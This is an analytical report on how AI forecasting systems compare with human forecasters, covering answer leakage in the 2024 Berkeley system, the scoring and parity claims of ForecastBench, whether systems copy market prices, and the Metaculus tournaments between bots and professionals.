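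This is reasonable evidence, but 20 questions can't rule out a small leak. A model that knew of one in ten of the period's major events would still fail all 20 questions about 12% of the time. The researchers also asked direct questions, which can miss knowledge that a different prompt brings out, as GPT-4o's answers about the Biden–Xi meeting show.

The system screened pages linked from a question's background text more strictly than articles found by search, which were the main source of news. For linked pages, it combined its date check with a list of approved news sites. This kept out social media and undated pages, but not articles that a publisher had edited later. For search results, Halawi and colleagues describe no safeguard except the date limits of Google News and NewsCatcher. The system downloaded the text when the researchers ran the test, so the text would have included any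 changes made since publication.

The audit's figures don't transfer directly to this test, because El Lahib and colleagues studied ordinary web search, not news services. News articles probably change less than reference pages such as a list of missile launches. Halawi and colleagues also ran their searches within about eight months of the first simulated dates, which left less time for changes. In the audit, 46.3% of Google pages contained later information for questions that opened in 2021, and 26.6% still did for questions from 2025, so a short delay doesn't remove the problem.

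The system also used each news service's default ranking to choose the top ten articles for each query, so later events could have influenced which articles it saw. GPT-3.5 then rated the articles again, but its training data ended in 2021, so it could not have favored articles because they had turned out to be right. However, it could rate only the articles the news services had already selected.

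The team kept only resolved questions and did not check whether every possible answer could have been known by then. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could be in the data only if the answer was Yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions, or about 35 of the 914, had resolved early in this way. If the system had scored perfectly on these instead of its average of 0.179, its overall score would have improved by about 0.007. The effect could be larger if these questions were harder than average, which is likely because they include surprising events.

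It is unclear whether the system could have exploited the pattern. Its prompts present the simulated date as today's date, so the model had no reason to think the question had already resolved. But the training set also included only questions that had resolved, before June 2023, so nearly all of those with distant deadlines must have resolved Yes. The fine-tuned model could have learned to expect a Yes whenever a deadline was far away. The effect was probably limited, because every training target was within 7.5 points of the crowd's forecast.

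The system does not seem to have copied the crowd's forecasts from its articles, since the two typically differed by about 24 percentage points.

None of these researchers measured how much leakage affected the Berkeley result. Halawi and colleagues report no estimate, Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the flaws they found would lower anyone's claimed performance, and El Lahib and colleagues did not repeat the Berkeley test with leak-free articles.

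The published results suggest a limit on how much leaks helped. Articles improved the system's score by 0.020, so leaks in them can't have contributed more than that unless the articles without leaks made the forecasts worse. If the whole gain had come from leaks, the full system would have scored about 0.199 without them and trailed the crowd by 0.050 instead of 0.030.

The true effect is probably much smaller, because recent news should help a forecaster and the system seldom behaved as if it had seen the answers. In the audit, the typical forecast based on leaked pages was within about 12 points of the outcome, while the Berkeley system rarely gave very low probabilities even when the crowd was nearly certain. Measuring the effect would require repeating the test with articles saved at the time, or asking the system about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench does.

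## ForecastBench, a test on questions nobody can yet answer

Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han, three of the four people behind the 2024 Berkeley system, later helped build ForecastBench, a test made up only of questions about events that haven't happened yet. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. The other authors include Ezra Karger, who also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock. In their paper, Karger and colleagues list Halawi and Zhang at Berkeley and Yueh-Han at New York University.

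An outcome that hasn't happened yet can't leak through training data, edited articles, search rankings or the choice of questions. But a system can still look up other forecasters' predictions, and this became the most disputed part of ForecastBench's results.

Using questions that nobody can yet answer delays the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, scoring starts 14 days after a team submits its forecasts, and the system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part on August 31, 2025, so it could not join the main leaderboard until October 20. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explained in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that a reliable estimate requires about 50 days of results.

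So far, ForecastBench has mostly tested forecasts of the near future. Its questions based on data series ask for forecasts 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so by late 2026 only the horizons of up to a year had come due. The first three-year answers will arrive in July 2027 and the first ten-year answers in 2034.

### How a round works

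Every two weeks, ForecastBench draws a set of questions from a bank that it updates each night. When Karger and colleagues described it, the bank held 6,435 questions of two types. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER), although not all of these are markets. One market question from September 2025 asked whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates from public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. One dataset question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025, than in an average 30-day period over the previous 360 days.

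In the original design, a round had 1,000 questions: 250 market questions, 250 dataset questions and 500 pairs made from them. A market question needs one forecast and a dataset question needs eight, one for each horizon. For a pair, the model gives a probability for each of the four combinations (both events happen, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does). According to the ForecastBench team's 2025 conference slides, this adds up to 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32) = 11,250 forecasts per model. Developers receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves too little time to answer them by hand.

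The pairs test whether a model accounts for the way events can depend on each other. A recession makes a record high for the stock market less likely but has no bearing on who wins the World Cup. Models did badly on the pairs, and the best one, GPT-4o, scored 0.130. Karger and colleagues estimated a human score by multiplying the superforecasters' separate probabilities, as if the events were always independent, and this still gave a better score of 0.076. By October 2025 a round had shrunk to 500 questions, 250 of each type.

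Many market questions stay open for months. Until a question resolves, the original rules score a forecast by its squared distance from the platform's forecast on the previous day. If someone forecast 0.70 and the crowd is now at 0.75, the score is 0.0025, and it becomes 0.09 if the event happens. This produces early results, but until the question resolves it rewards agreement with the crowd, whether or not the crowd is right.

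### The first scores

The researchers gave 200 of the unpaired questions to the 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, and tested 17 language models on the same questions. Some versions of each model also received what the paper calls freeze values, which are the platform's current forecast for a market question and the latest figure in the series for a dataset question.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
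|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values and news | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without either | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The best model did about as well as people with no forecasting experience, but only when given the freeze values. Superforecasters beat it by 0.026, and the researchers estimated a less than one in a thousand probability of so large a gap arising by chance. The overall score is the average of the dataset and market columns. Since the comparison had 422 dataset results and only 76 market results, each market result counts more than five times as much as each dataset result.

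The researchers gave the models news articles found with the Berkeley project's search system, but the articles did not help. Claude scored slightly worse with them than without them, whereas articles had improved the score by 0.020 in the Berkeley test. The platform's forecast may already reflect the news, and news articles seldom help with questions about a data series. Some of the gain in the Berkeley test may also have come from leaked outcomes. None of the ten best results comes from a model that had news without freeze values, so those results can't separate these explanations.

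### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024, while every new model answers new questions. Raw Brier scores can't rank them, because a model could score better just by getting an easier set. Bastani and colleagues therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score in October 2025:

adjusted score = average of (Brier score − difficulty of the question) + a constant

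For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the platform's forecast on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 0.70 and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 0.80 scores 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market. A forecaster who repeats that day's price always gets an adjusted score of zero before the constant is added.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them. It assumes that each score is the sum of an effect for the forecaster and an effect for the question. Suppose an older model scored 0.20 on a set of questions where the superforecasters scored 0.12. On a later set, the older model scores 0.15 and a new model scores 0.09. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.08 and the new model beat it by 0.06, so the method ranks the superforecasters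 ahead of the new model by 0.02, even though the two answered different questions.

This works only if the older model would trail by about the same amount on both sets of questions. The older model must also be reasonably up to date, because a model's scores worsen as its knowledge ages, which would make new questions look harder than they are. The difficulty estimates therefore exclude models more than a year past their training cutoff. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the method's weakness. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so comparing them depends entirely on the models in between.

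The constant is the average difficulty of the questions, and it puts the result back on the familiar Brier scale. It changes over time. *The Copier Line* (2026), by an analyst who writes as Dominus, showed that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, on a scale where higher is better, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The score fell because the constant had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved. Published scores can therefore be compared only if they are from the same date, and ratios between them mean little.

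The scale on which higher is better dates from March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, defined the Brier Index as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes an index of about 70.6%, which is the score of someone who says 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that doesn't. It is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

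The three authors first claimed that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim after two readers objected. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance from the outcome in percentage points. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance therefore expects an index of 58 if she says 70%, but 70 if she says 100%. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten or more independent questions. It doesn't affect the ranking, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before it takes the square root.

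### The shrinking gap

| Results from | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Projected date of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (unadjusted) | 0.096 | 0.122, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None given |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101, GPT-4.5 | November 2026 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103, Cassi AI and xAI's Grok 4.20 | March 2027 |

Karger and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training a model to match the superforecasters would take about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, though the top of their plausible range was almost 900 times the bottom. They gave no date for when this would happen.

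By October 2025 there were enough models to draw a trend. The best score had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues projected from this trend that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the date to March 2027. When they fitted the line to the Brier Index instead, the date became May 2027, only because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. They warned that the interval covers errors in fitting the line but not the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down.

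Superforecasters expected a longer wait. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

The gap closed sooner, at least on the leaderboard. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On market questions, the superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, but an entry from the company Cassi AI overtook them on June 29.

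### What the institute claimed in July 2026

On July 16, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters in overall accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. xAI and Google DeepMind also had systems in this group. *AIA Forecaster* made the same claim in 2025, but based it on a retrospective test using past ForecastBench questions.

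The evidence was a set of p-values, each giving the probability that a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear by chance if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually conclude that a difference is real only when the p-value is below 0.05.

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, because too little data can also produce one. A test with ten questions could distinguish hardly anyone from a superforecaster. Google DeepMind's p-value of 0.14 means that the measured gap was a little over one standard error. A true gap twice that size would fit the results as well as no gap, since both are equally far from what the institute measured. Cassi's measured gap was much smaller, which makes parity more believable, but the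 uncertainty is still wide.

To show equality, the institute would have to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as equal, perhaps 0.005 on the Brier scale, and then show that the whole plausible range of the gap falls within that limit. The announcement includes no such test. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen was careful on this point in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He wrote that AI forecasters are now close to skilled people, and defined "parity" as the two being statistically indistinguishable.

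The institute itself listed most of the reasons for caution. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical link to them becomes less reliable with time. The results could change as more questions resolve, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The institute added that the superforecasters' median is only a reference point, which AI systems could still surpass.

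The announcement also mentioned 17 entries that ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and lists systems about ten days after they enter. Its rankings had misled people before. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April. The institute's analysis suggests that early rankings are fairly stable, and 17 entries are harder to dismiss than four, but some of them probably rank there by luck. One superforecaster in the February survey had predicted that, with enough attempts, some system would eventually pass the mark by chance.

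### Objections to the human benchmark

The most persistent critic has been Good Judgment, which has an obvious interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) mainly objects that the benchmark compares improving models with a human score from a single exercise two years earlier.

The institute accepts the point and has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that the results of another single exercise would also become outdated, and proposed a permanent competition in which people and machines keep updating their forecasts. It is unclear how much the age of the human scores matters. Superforecasters' judgment has probably not changed much since 2024, but many now use language models for research, which Bastani and colleagues noted could make them more accurate. ForecastBench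 has not measured how accurate superforecasters are when they use 2026 models.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although forecasters do better in teams. This is only partly right, because they could discuss their forecasts during the second half of the exercise. Its objection to the small number of forecasts is stronger. Questions received eight forecasts on average and sometimes only three, while Good Judgment typically assigns at least 16 people to a question. It also combines their forecasts with more elaborate methods than a median and lets them revise as news arrives.

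Someone responding to the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results made the opposite complaint. They said the leaderboard compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats its individual members, and that it would be fairer to compare one model with one person or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. This was a reasonable criticism of the 2025 results, when the best entry was GPT-4.5 alone, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

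### Objections to the questions

Dataset questions suit machines because a program can look up a long series and calculate how often it has risen by 10% in a month far more easily than a person can. The templates and sources have also been public since 2024, so developers can train on similar questions, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time. The institute responds that market questions test human-like skill better because they often concern unusual events, so it highlighted Cassi's lead on them.

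Good Judgment doubts that the two types of question differ so clearly. It pointed out that the market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both depend on well-kept statistics. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new political situations with little data, or want a range of possible numbers instead of a Yes or No.

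Another limitation is that, by Dominus' figures, the price in half of the market questions was within five points of 0% or 100%, so the platform's forecast was already nearly certain. Good forecasters have little room to stand out on those questions, and much of the difference in scores comes from the other half. The institute planned new dataset questions for autumn 2026, along with questions answered with a range of values. These additions would not resolve the objection that the questions differ from those decision-makers ask, which limits what parity on ForecastBench means more than it undermines the scores.

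### Copying the market

Systems on the main leaderboard receive the platform's forecast for each market question, taken ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that several models were copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the platform's. It gave exactly the same number on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts were typically half a percentage point away. This explained why GPT-4.5 led on market questions even though newer models had entered since.

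The institute kept a second leaderboard, called Baseline, for models without prices, search tools or other aids. The best scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year on Baseline, more than twice as fast as the 0.015 on the main board. So the models were getting better at forecasting, but access to market prices had made this harder to see on the main board. The claims about superforecasters rest on the main board, though, and Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether that board's top systems forecast independently or collect market prices indirectly.

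Good Judgment cited a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was below 90 percent. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. This is suggestive, but the Federal Reserve decides on rates only eight times a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions. The test was also retrospective, and this account of it comes from Good Judgment, one of the contestants.

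### Does anyone beat the price?

Dominus examined this question across the whole leaderboard in August 2026, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The analyst is pseudonymous and published the work on a forum without peer review, but the post includes the code and formulas and reproduces the superforecasters' published score to within rounding. The institute's staff also answered questions about the scoring.

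The adjusted score already measures each forecaster against the market, so Dominus only had to ask whether it was reliably above or below zero. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions, the analysis redrew the questions at random 2,000 times and recorded how much the average score varied. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 entries were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Two came close:

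| Forecaster | Brier score relative to the market | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's entry of May 10, 2026 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters (median) | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

A negative number means the entry did better than the market. Each result would be significant on its own, but about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and chance would make about two of them look significantly better even if none had a real advantage.

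Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in 2024, before anyone had a score. But it is not fair for Cassi, which the institute named in July because it had come top on market questions. The August test reused much of the same data, so Cassi was already likely to do well on it.

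Dominus also describes the result incorrectly. The post's headline is that no forecaster demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the adjusted score uses the price from the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. That newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 on questions where both are known. Entries would therefore look about 0.008 better against the price they received, and some might pass the test. By Dominus' count, 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries score better than copying the older price would, and 34 score better than copying the newer one would.

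The newer price is still a sensible standard for systems that can search the web, because they could have looked it up before submitting. The institute gave Dominus this reason for using it. That standard is too strict for a model with no tools.

The institute runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, with the market price and without it. Without the price, their typical Brier Index on market questions was 51.5, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, which is still lower than the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it unchanged.

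On the same scale, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6 on August 11, 2026, the latest date with detailed scores. Both are well above the score for copying the market price, so neither could have come from copying alone. The superforecasters were also given the price, and some mentioned it in their written reasons. It is harder to tell how much the best AI systems contribute beyond the market price, because outside teams don't publish what they feed their models. In several highly ranked anonymous entries, between 41% and 67% of forecasts fell within half a point of the market price. Those forecasts may have been copied from the price, or they may have matched it because the questions were nearly settled.

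*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar finding from a retrospective test on 400 ForecastBench questions. The comparison included leading systems from the leaderboard and a baseline with no language model, which repeated the crowd's forecast on market questions and used past frequencies on dataset questions. Only the method introduced in the paper beat the baseline significantly overall.

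### Waiting for new human scores

The new superforecaster round would settle some of these disputes, because people and machines would again answer the same questions at the same time. No results had appeared by early December 2026. Some commentators already treat parity as a fact. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* opens by claiming that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and gives ForecastBench as an example.

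The same essay, which draws on conversations with the institute's staff, is more cautious about other kinds of forecast, including conditional questions. These ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. They matter most for decisions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The staff thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new experiment to measure the difference.

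Metaculus has more recent human scores for ordinary questions because it pays professionals to forecast alongside the bots each season. In its latest comparison, which Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on December 1, the professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

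## Later systems and the live tournaments against human forecasters

The bots that matched Metaculus's professional forecasters in 2026 work in much the same stages as the 2024 Berkeley system. Developers have since changed how the systems search for information and combine forecasts, and the underlying models have improved a great deal. Developers usually made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

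### Which parts of the 2024 design lasted

Two later systems are useful comparisons. *AIA Forecaster* describes one built by the hedge fund Bridgewater. The other belongs to the company Cassi, and the Forecasting Research Institute outlined how it works when it reported that Cassi led ForecastBench.

| Stage | Berkeley system (2024) | AIA Forecaster (2025) | Cassi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | One round of queries, some based on sub-questions | Several agents, each choosing new queries after reading earlier results | Sub-questions and queries |
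| Selection | GPT-3.5 rates articles for relevance | Left to each agent | Filter for relevance and recency |
| Forecasts | Six, from two versions of GPT-4 | One from each agent | Several, from different models |
| Combination | Weighted average | A supervising model searches again to settle disagreements | Another model analyzes the reasoning and gives the final forecast |
| Final correction | None | Platt scaling | None in the outline |

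Cassi's outline is close to the Berkeley design. The AIA Forecaster differs mainly in how it searches. The Berkeley system wrote all its queries before reading any articles. In the Starship example, it would have found news that a frozen valve had stopped the first attempt, but it could not then have looked up how long such repairs usually take. The AIA Forecaster can do this because it searches with agents, which are language models that decide their own next step. According to the report, this kind of search produces far better forecasts than a single round of searching.

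The report also describes a test of the system on live questions without search, in which the Brier score was 3.6 times as large. The full system scored 0.100 on its live questions, which implies a score of about 0.36 without search, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A model with outdated knowledge can evidently be confident and wrong about current events.

Metaculus found a smaller effect. In its spring 2026 tournament, eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, including no search. The bot with the news service AskNews averaged 3.23 points per question and the best of the others 3.47, a negligible difference. AskNews did better than no research, but Metaculus reports that the two confidence intervals overlapped. The bots searched in simple ways, so this doesn't contradict the AIA result, but it suggests that the choice of search provider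 matters little.

The AIA researchers found that the plain mean of many runs was hard to beat. As in the Berkeley trials, results were worse when a language model read all the forecasts and chose one number, and the researchers noticed that the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success when the supervising model looked for points on which the forecasts disagreed, such as the base rate, and searched for the answer.

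Cassi reached the top of ForecastBench even though its last step resembles the one that failed for both teams. Newer models may be better at judging other models' reasoning, or the step may involve more than the outline mentions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* lists an earlier Cassi entry, "ensemble_2_crowdadj", whose name suggests that it also adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's. That would help only on questions that already have a crowd forecast.

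The six Berkeley forecasts all came from versions of GPT-4 and were so similar that averaging them gained little. Developers now often mix models from different companies. Jan Flatley-Feldman's nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament, includes xAI's Grok because its errors differ from those of the other models. When Metaculus compared bots with its professional forecasters, the best single bot trailed by 4.5 points and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse because each added bot was weaker than the ones before.

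Metaculus gives its own bots a shortened form of the Berkeley scratchpad. In this prompt of about 30 lines, the model has to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes before it gives a probability. The exact wording seems to matter less with stronger models, and the amount of reasoning matters more. Metaculus ran eight models at two reasoning settings, and all eight did better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 250 tries, although the comparisons used the same questions and so were not fully independent.

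### Correcting cautious forecasts

The AIA researchers, like the Berkeley team, found that language models hedge. A model might say 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Their system corrects this at the end with Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability p to a new probability q:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Developers fit a and b on questions that have already resolved. If a is above 1, the correction pushes probabilities away from 50%. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, for example, 60% becomes 65% and 90% becomes 96%.

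Metaculus found that this correction improved the Brier score of the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The FiveThirtyNine bot beat the crowd's score of 0.0952 only after the correction, which improved its score from 0.0999 to 0.0934.

The same approach did not help the Berkeley system, probably because that system was already about as well calibrated as the crowd. The correction helps forecasters that are consistently too cautious but hurts those that are already confident enough. Bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey in spring 2026 disagreed about whether to use it. In an earlier survey of developers in the fall 2025 tournament, prize winners who kept their bots from giving extreme probabilities tended to score higher than other prize winners. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, so one confident mistake can cancel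 many small gains.

### Fine-tuning on outcomes

Halawi and colleagues avoided training directly on outcomes because they feared it would cause miscalibration. Several newer projects train on outcomes, including OpenForecaster, from researchers at the Max Planck Society, and Foresight-32B, from the company Lightning Rod.

One way to do this safely is reinforcement learning, which the British startup Mantic used on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model forecasts resolved questions, and training reinforces the forecasts that score better, so the model never has to copy a 0 or a 1. A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts. The model can also learn to make forecasts that differ from the crowd's, which the Berkeley filter discouraged.

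The results are promising but mostly come from retrospective tests. Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, compared with 0.211 for a model about seven times its size that had no such training. The Berkeley system also scored 0.179, but on different questions. Mantic's training raised its model's Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from the second quarter of 2025, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenForecaster and Foresight-32B improved on the open models they started from but did not match the best commercial models of their time. Foresight-32B's one live success was first place on the sports questions of the Prophet Arena benchmark.

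Imitating the crowd has done less well. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 so that its forecasts would match the site's community prediction more closely. They did, but in the fall 2025 tournament, which scored forecasts against real outcomes, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. One possible reason is that the community predictions used for tuning were out of date. The Berkeley targets were better in this respect because they moved from the crowd's forecast toward the true outcome.

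### What good engineering is worth

Metaculus estimated that good engineering around a model, often called scaffolding, improves forecasts as much as about nine months of model progress. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best custom bots beat a plain bot running GPT-5 by 5 to 11 points per question. The best plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly six to twelve months of progress, with nine months in the middle of the range.

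The estimate probably favors the engineers because it uses the five best bots from a large field, and some of them were lucky. The comparison also mixes the effects of engineering and newer models, because developers could upgrade during a season while Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged. In spring 2026, the best plain bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten top bot makers who answered the survey used GPT-5.4.

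Some evidence points the other way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted in July 2026 that the estimate was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low. Plain bots have slipped in the rankings since early 2025, when one came first. The best plain bot finished 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The last two results are both about a tenth of the way down the field, so most of the change came during 2025. A later Astral Codex Ten essay puts ordinary models only about six months behind the specialized systems.

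Metaculus concluded from a survey of 39 bot makers after the fall 2025 tournament that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses a frontier model. The prize winners made about 28 model calls per question and the others about 7. But in the spring survey, none of the 33 bot features tested correlated reliably with score after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4. Surveys of this kind also can't show whether a feature made a bot better or whether better developers tended to choose it.

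Much of the engineering consists of avoiding mistakes. Flatley-Feldman's bot lost 80 points on one question because of a unit error and about 150 by missing ten questions. Other bots have mistaken open questions for resolved ones and submitted nearly certain forecasts. Development time had almost no correlation with scores in the fall survey, and seven of the ten best bot makers in spring were hobbyists.

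### The AIA Forecaster's claim of parity

The claim that the AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters rests on two past rounds of ForecastBench, in which its Brier score was 0.108 and that of the median superforecaster forecast was 0.111. The two scores are statistically indistinguishable, but the system could search the web and may have found information from after the forecast dates.

The researchers took leakage more seriously than earlier teams did. They built a tool to detect search results containing information from after the forecast date, and found such leaks in 1.65% of results. El Lahib and colleagues found leaks in about a third of the pages they collected, although their method and definition were different. Even a rate of 1.65% can affect many questions, because each forecast draws on many results. If each question used 50 results and the leaks were spread at random, more than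 half of the questions would have at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share.

The size of the effect depends on how useful the leaks were. In an experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, leaked pages improved the score by 0.134 on questions whose answers were online. If the AIA Forecaster gained that much on one question in 45, leaks would account for its whole lead of 0.003, though losing that lead would hardly affect a claim of parity. If it gained that much on one question in five, it would have been about 0.024 behind without the leaks, roughly the gap between superforecasters and the general public.

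The researchers also ran a live trial on 64 prediction markets from August 15 to 26, 2025. The system scored 0.100, close to the market's score. They acknowledge that 64 questions were too few to separate the system from the market. The trial did not include superforecasters, so it can't confirm the comparison with them.

The larger of their two market tests used 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The researchers describe these questions as much harder than ForecastBench's. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The Berkeley system showed the same pattern against its crowd in 2024.

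### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus has compared bots with people in live tournaments since the third quarter of 2024, under rules that have changed little. In spring 2026, it opened a new question every two hours and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer. Ten Pro Forecasters answered about a third of the questions and had three days for each. The pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see those forecasts.

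To form a team, Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the professionals did not answer and takes the top ten. This prevents luck on the shared questions from deciding who makes the team. For binary questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

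If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to No. For example, if the bots give an event a 60% probability and the professionals give it 75%, the bots score −22 when it happens and +47 when it doesn't. A score of zero means the two teams gave the same probability to what happened.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
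| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the published p-value. A score of −20.0 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

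The gap between the bots and the professionals did not shrink in the first year, although the models improved. This is partly because the 2025 seasons added multiple-choice and numerical questions to the binary ones used in 2024, and Metaculus notes that the professionals' lead tends to be larger on these new types. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −14.8 on binary questions, −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −23.2 on numerical questions. Even on binary questions alone, they were no closer to the professionals than in 2024.

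Chance could account for much of the rest. The intervals are so wide that a true score of −15 in all four seasons would fit the data. A single question can also move the average a lot. One asked whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of the site's Quarterly Cup in early 2025, and the answer was Yes. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* shows that the bots said 81% and the professionals 0.7%. If those were the team forecasts, the question was worth 475 points to the bots, which adds nearly 5 points to an average over a hundred questions. The bots were right mainly because they were optimistic about AI, and they had failed to find out that the leading bots were then ranked 277th and 299th.

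The professionals may have improved too, since they can use the same models as the bots. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made participants' forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate, though skilled forecasters probably gain less.

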